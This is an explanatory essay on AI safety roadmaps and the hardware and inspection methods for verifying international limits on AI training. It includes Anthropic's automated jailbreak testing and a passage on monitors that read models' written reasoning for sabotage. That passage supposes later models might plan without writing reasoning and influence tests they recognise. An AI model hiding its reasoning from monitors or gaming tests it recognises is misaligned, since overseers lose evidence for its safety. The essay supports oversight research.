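| OpenAI: strengthen safeguards for its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Before the run continues | OpenAI | The run stays paused | By OpenAI's account, restarted on 28 August 2026 |

The clearest success is the second goal. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The goal, as originally worded in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), was for an internal method to match or exceed what all those outsiders could find together. The company built an automated attacker and compared it with the best human entry on eight questions, against three versions of its safeguards. It won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months.

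This is close to a well-written milestone because Anthropic fixed the result, the comparison and the date in advance. Its weakness is that Anthropic both ran the comparison and graded it. The original goal covered safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones. The result measures how well Anthropic can attack its safeguards rather than how well they resist attack, so users become safer only if the company fixes the weaknesses those attacks find.

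Anthropic handled the research environment goal fairly well. It announced the delay ten days before the original deadline and explained that it wanted to spend the resources on more urgent security work. In the final report, it admitted that the team didn't concentrate on the physical security controls in the original description.

The alignment goal is more troubling. It involved checking Anthropic's models, and a sample of their training data, against Claude's Constitution, which describes how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. Anthropic did much of what it planned, but tested its own arguments for the models' alignment less extensively than intended. It also stopped routine checks of the training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

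That may mean that the existing reviews are good, or that the new check was too weak to find what they missed. Planting known problems in a copy of the data could help show which. A clean result is reassuring if the check finds 19 out of 20 planted problems, but means very little if it finds 4. Anthropic's roadmap had seven goals with dates in May, including this one, and five in October, none of them under alignment. The company says it is reconsidering which alignment goals would be most useful and still promises to keep the public document up to date, but alignment is the area where an outsider would most want to see progress.

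Critics object that these goals are voluntary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes an initially negative reaction, but points out that Anthropic didn't weaken any existing protections. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers pause, the least careful ones will set the pace. There is also a reasonable case for goals without penalties, because a company punished for missing its goals may choose easy ones. But that case holds only if outsiders can see when a goal has been missed or made easier, so the public record of changes is valuable.

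OpenAI's pause stopped training until the company was satisfied with its safeguards, while Anthropic's roadmap goals carry no such consequence. But OpenAI paused training after something had gone wrong, and it decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. A stronger version would require a safety case, judged by outside reviewers, before a large training run could continue. This would also fit the advice of Feakins and colleagues to begin a safety case during design, when changes are still possible.

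Both companies have since asked for government oversight. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers of the most capable models answer to a government agency with the power to act on their test results. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on behalf of OpenAI for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. Until a government adopts a measure like these, the companies will mostly continue to assess themselves.

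### Why progress is hard to score

None of these plans rates safety methods on anything like NASA's readiness levels. Dalrymple's 2024 plan came closest, aiming for levels 7 to 9 on a scale for verifiers that he and his colleagues had proposed. But that scale describes how strong a guarantee a method would give if it worked, so a verifier could rate level 9 without ever having worked on a useful system. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, in use since 2023, describe how much protection a model needs. The company now relies more on written arguments because it can't specify in advance which tests will be sufficient.

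A readiness scale also works best when the thing being tested stays the same. If a battery survives 500 cycles, engineers can expect an identical battery to do the same next year. AI developers replace their models every few months, so evidence about one model may not apply to the next. Anthropic's comparison of human and automated attackers covered three generations of safeguards, though its jailbreak attempts spanned less than five months.

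For example, many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can have another model check it for signs of sabotage. In 2024 Bowman expected later systems to be able to plan without writing down their reasoning, which might let them influence the result of any test they recognised.

Suppose a monitor catches 95 of 100 planted sabotage attempts by one model but only 60 of 100 by its successor, because the successor writes down less of its reasoning. The developer has lost part of its evidence for safety, even though the monitor hasn't changed. A roadmap that marked "monitoring of written reasoning" as complete after the first test would now be wrong. To avoid this, planners can record which model each result applies to and treat the result as expired when the developer trains a new model. They can then report progress as the share of safety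 claims with current evidence, which can fall as well as rise.

Dangerous capabilities may also arrive before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its AI systems could do the work of large, top-tier research teams, including in AI and weapons development. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but its main security goal isn't due until July 2027. If the capability arrived in March, the company could meet that deadline and still be about four months late.

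For each safeguard, planners can record the date they expect it to be ready and the earliest date the capability it is meant to control could plausibly arrive. If both dates slip by three months, the safeguard is late but the risk is roughly the same. If the capability arrives six months early, the risk grows even though the safeguard is on time and the roadmap shows no delay. For the most dangerous capabilities, the plan therefore needs a trigger as well as a deadline. It should name the test result that would show the capability has arrived, and the training or deployment that has to stop if the safeguard isn't ready.

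## Planning the technology to verify AI agreements

If one AI company stops training because a safeguard isn't ready, its rivals can keep training and overtake it. Countries face the same problem. They could agree on a common limit, but each would want proof that the others were keeping to it. Much of the technology for proving this is untested or doesn't exist yet, so several research groups have worked backward from an agreement to the technology it would need.

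The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, describes an ideal end state in which one party can show another that it is following the agreed rules while both keep their most important secrets. Those secrets include a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, proposes a more ambitious end state. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its technical governance team argues that countries should have an "Off Switch", the ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere if they decide to. The team expects that countries will need to use it, but people who disagree about that could still agree to build it.

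### Working back from a limit on training

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), another MIRI report, works out what countries would need to verify an agreement that caps the computation anyone may use to train a model. Scher and Thiergart don't consider a cap the ideal rule, because computation is only a proxy for danger. Better methods let developers train more capable models with less computation, and a model can become more dangerous through further training after the main run. They would prefer a rule that all frontier development follow a safety case, but think researchers understand AI safety too poorly to plan around such a rule.

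Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, divide the verifier's task into four requirements:

| What the verifier has to show | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|
| Declarations are accurate | It trains a model and declares that the chips were serving customers |
| The declared work follows the rules | It declares a run above the cap and hopes nobody notices |
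| Known data centres do no undeclared work | It trains a secret model alongside the declared work |
| There are no large hidden groups of chips | It builds a data centre underground |

All four are necessary, but the calculation differs from an ordinary plan's because an opponent chooses where to attack. Suppose the verifier would catch 90% of violations of each of the first three kinds and 30% of the fourth, hiding chips. A cheating country would hide its chips, so the chance of catching it is 30%. Raising the other three figures to 99% would not change that, but adding a second, independent way to find hidden chips, also with a 30% chance of success, would raise it to 51%.

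For known data centres, the verifier can add up the work the chips did. Suppose a run at the cap takes 10,000 chips 100 days, or 1 million chip-days. Over the same period, a data centre with 15,000 chips can supply 1.5 million chip-days. If inspectors confirm that 800,000 of those chip-days went to serving customers, the remaining 700,000 are too few for a run at the cap.

But developers can increasingly spread one run over several data centres, and two such sites would have 1.4 million chip-days left. So the verifier has to do the sum for the whole country. If the country has 5 million chips, a consistent error of 1% could hide 5 million chip-days, enough for five forbidden runs.

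### How the checks work

Under a chip register, owners declare which AI chips they have and where the chips are, and report every sale. Inspectors count random samples, and cameras watch for chips leaving the building. New chips are fairly easy to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of the millions already in use.

A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip is at most 600 kilometres away if the signal and its reply take 4 milliseconds in total. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If someone extracts the key, another computer can answer in the chip's place.

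Chips can also keep records of their work. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could issue signed certificates stating which code and data produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

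Network monitoring uses separate devices, called taps, that sample the data passing between chips. The verifier compares the sample with what the declared work should produce. To protect secrets, a tap can record only a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the data. If the owner later presents different data, the code won't match.

Someone still has to examine the real data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. Neither side could see the other's data, and only an agreed result, such as "below the cap", could leave the centre.

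The verifier could also use a trusted data centre to re-run random segments of a declared training run and see whether the results match. If 10% of the segments are false, checking 30 of them will catch at least one about 96% of the time. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 26%. A cheating country might construct false records that pass the test, and researchers don't yet have a complete defence against this.

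Re-running declared work shows whether it happened, but not whether the chips also did undeclared work. Power meters can help detect undeclared work, because it raises electricity use above what the declared work needs.

Another approach is to limit communication between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, produces about 200 gigabytes of corrections at each training step, which groups training it together in the usual way have to exchange. A written answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes. The limit would therefore block large training runs while letting the chips answer questions, though it could also block video, and new training methods might need less communication.

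Finally, people can reveal what the equipment misses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, so a large secret project would involve many potential whistleblowers. Inspectors could also interview staff, and intelligence agencies could look for hidden sites. These methods will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work.

Baker and colleagues group the main mechanisms into six layers: on-chip features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer would cover all four requirements. They call the layers "largely independent", but taps and sensors would probably send their data to the same kind of trusted data centre, and a security flaw in that kind of data centre could defeat both layers.

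### A guard beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops a proposal that can combine monitoring with enforcement. ARIA commissioned the work, and the two directors of its Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple and Ammann, are co-authors.

In one version, a small secure processor sits next to each AI chip in a sealed enclosure. The processor can record what the chip does, control which other chips it communicates with, or stop it from running without a current licence. If someone breaks the seal, the enclosure destroys the chip. The guarantees are "flexible" because an international authority could change the rules without replacing the hardware.

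That flexibility is also a risk, since whoever controls the rules might be able to shut down a rival's data centres. One safeguard is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes between hardware changes built into new chips and those retrofitted to existing ones. The choice between them has a large effect on the schedule.

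### How long would it take?

| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Need little preparation | Comparatively quick to set up | Likely to be effective, with strong precedent |
| Devices added to existing chips or networks | Open to evasion until research makes substantial progress | Perhaps only several months | 1–2 years to develop, about another year to produce and fit |
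| New security features inside chips | As above, and may require replacing millions of chips | Several years | At least 2 years to develop, over a year to replace existing chips |
| Checking rules for data centres as a whole | Possible after progress on a list of research problems | Not possible today, but possible with five years of serious effort | Likely feasible with strong political will, but most methods need years of research |

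Scher and Thiergart also estimate that a chip register would take less than a year and location checks by signal two to four years.

The largest disagreement is over added devices. Harack and colleagues' "several months" is a best case for simple, narrow-purpose hardware, and they say the cost and time of installing it at scale are still unknown. Scher and Thiergart's estimate is for a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, and they assume a leading state may spend billions of dollars trying to defeat it. Baker and colleagues add that the strongest taps must reach the traffic between individual chips. The equipment carrying this traffic is proprietary and sometimes comes in the same package as the chip, so a device that is quick to build may capture only part of the traffic.

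The groups also disagree about Confidential Computing, a security feature that chips already have. Harack and colleagues think it could allow a rapid start, while the others doubt that it would withstand a determined state. The doubts seem justified, since Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology.

Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because the groups behind them overlap. Scher, Aarne and one of Baker's co-authors, Miles Brundage, all contributed to Harack and colleagues' report.

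Cost estimates are less complete. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. Adding devices should be much cheaper per chip than replacing the chips, but precise checks might need one device for every chip, so factories would have to make millions. One device per rack of servers would cost less but leave a larger margin of error.

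### Why avoiding new chips saves time

If verification relies on new chip features, chip makers are on the critical path. Companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei would have to change some of the most complicated products in the world, and rival governments would have to trust the result even though nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Existing chips would also keep working while factories produced the new ones, and a flaw in the new hardware might be impossible to repair.

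A separate device can be slower and simpler than an AI chip. Older factories can make it, perhaps with both sides watching, and engineers can replace it if it has a flaw. Scher and Thiergart estimate that countries starting in January 2027 could fit such devices between January 2029 and January 2030, and that redesigned chips would become a large share of the total only after that. At the slow end of that range, the devices may save little time over redesigned chips. Inspections and limits on connections between groups of chips could start sooner because they mostly use existing technology.

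All these routes depend on knowing where the chips are. Engineers can't attach a device to a chip they haven't found, and more chips go untracked every month without a register. Since a register is one of the quickest measures to set up, it makes sense to start with it, even before countries agree on a rule.

### Evasion, falling compute needs and political will

A determined country might hide chips underwater or divide them among many small sites. Satellites can't reliably tell an AI data centre from other large buildings. The best response is to track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings, though this works less well for chips that a country hid before tracking began. Evading one check can also expose a country to another. An underwater data centre may be invisible from space, for example, but few companies know how to build one, and their staff might reveal the project.

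Falling compute needs are harder to deal with. If better chips and training methods cut the number of chips needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds every year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years, well below the thousands that Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to detect. They accept that verification can't hold back a given capability indefinitely. It would instead be used to watch the most advanced systems while people prepare defences against what those systems can do. Countries could buy more time by restricting chip production, but that would be costly. An agreement therefore also needs a separate plan, with its own dates, for preparing those defences.

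The objection about political will is partly an objection to the estimates, because they all assume serious effort. Harack and colleagues say that without such effort, AI computations "will remain largely unverifiable". Supporters reply that technology can make agreement easier, as when better ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. A crisis could also change minds quickly, and governments would then have to use whatever tools were ready. This is a good argument for inexpensive research and pilots now, but not for spending $120 billion on chips before anyone has agreed to a rule.

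### After "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and 1,293 by the time Financial Express published *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter, and stresses that it asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

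The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several signatories who had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

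Policy researchers soon offered more specific plans. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes faster development of verification technology, although they aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be better to begin with American rules and extend them abroad. That would also make verification easier at first, since a government can order companies on its own territory to open their data centres to inspectors.

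In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. A later step would cap the share used for research on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research. They think the extra year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to set up stronger rules.

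Their cap would be harder to check than a limit on the size of a training run. A power meter can show that chips are busy, but an auditor would have to judge whether an experiment makes AI safer or more capable, and many experiments do both.

Engineers are already testing some of the hardware. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the British engineering company Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification equipment on H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves.

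The field is very small. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that it has about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects worldwide. He estimates that total spending on technical research for international verification is less than £15 million, which is less than ARIA once offered a single organisation for machine-learning work. Milton acknowledges that he has a commercial interest in more funding. Baker and colleagues report separate grants for hardware, including $4.1 million for flexible guarantees in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

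A useful milestone for these pilots would be for the monitors to catch at least 19 of 20 attempts by attackers to disguise training as customer service by the end of 2027. A system that catches only 80% of such attempts on average would pass this test about 7% of the time.

Researchers need trials at real data centres to learn whether inspectors would find hidden chips or keep a site's secrets, because tests on a rack can't show either. The UK did something similar around 1990, when it ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out whether it could prove compliance without revealing confidential information. Milton suggests similar experiments in British data centres.
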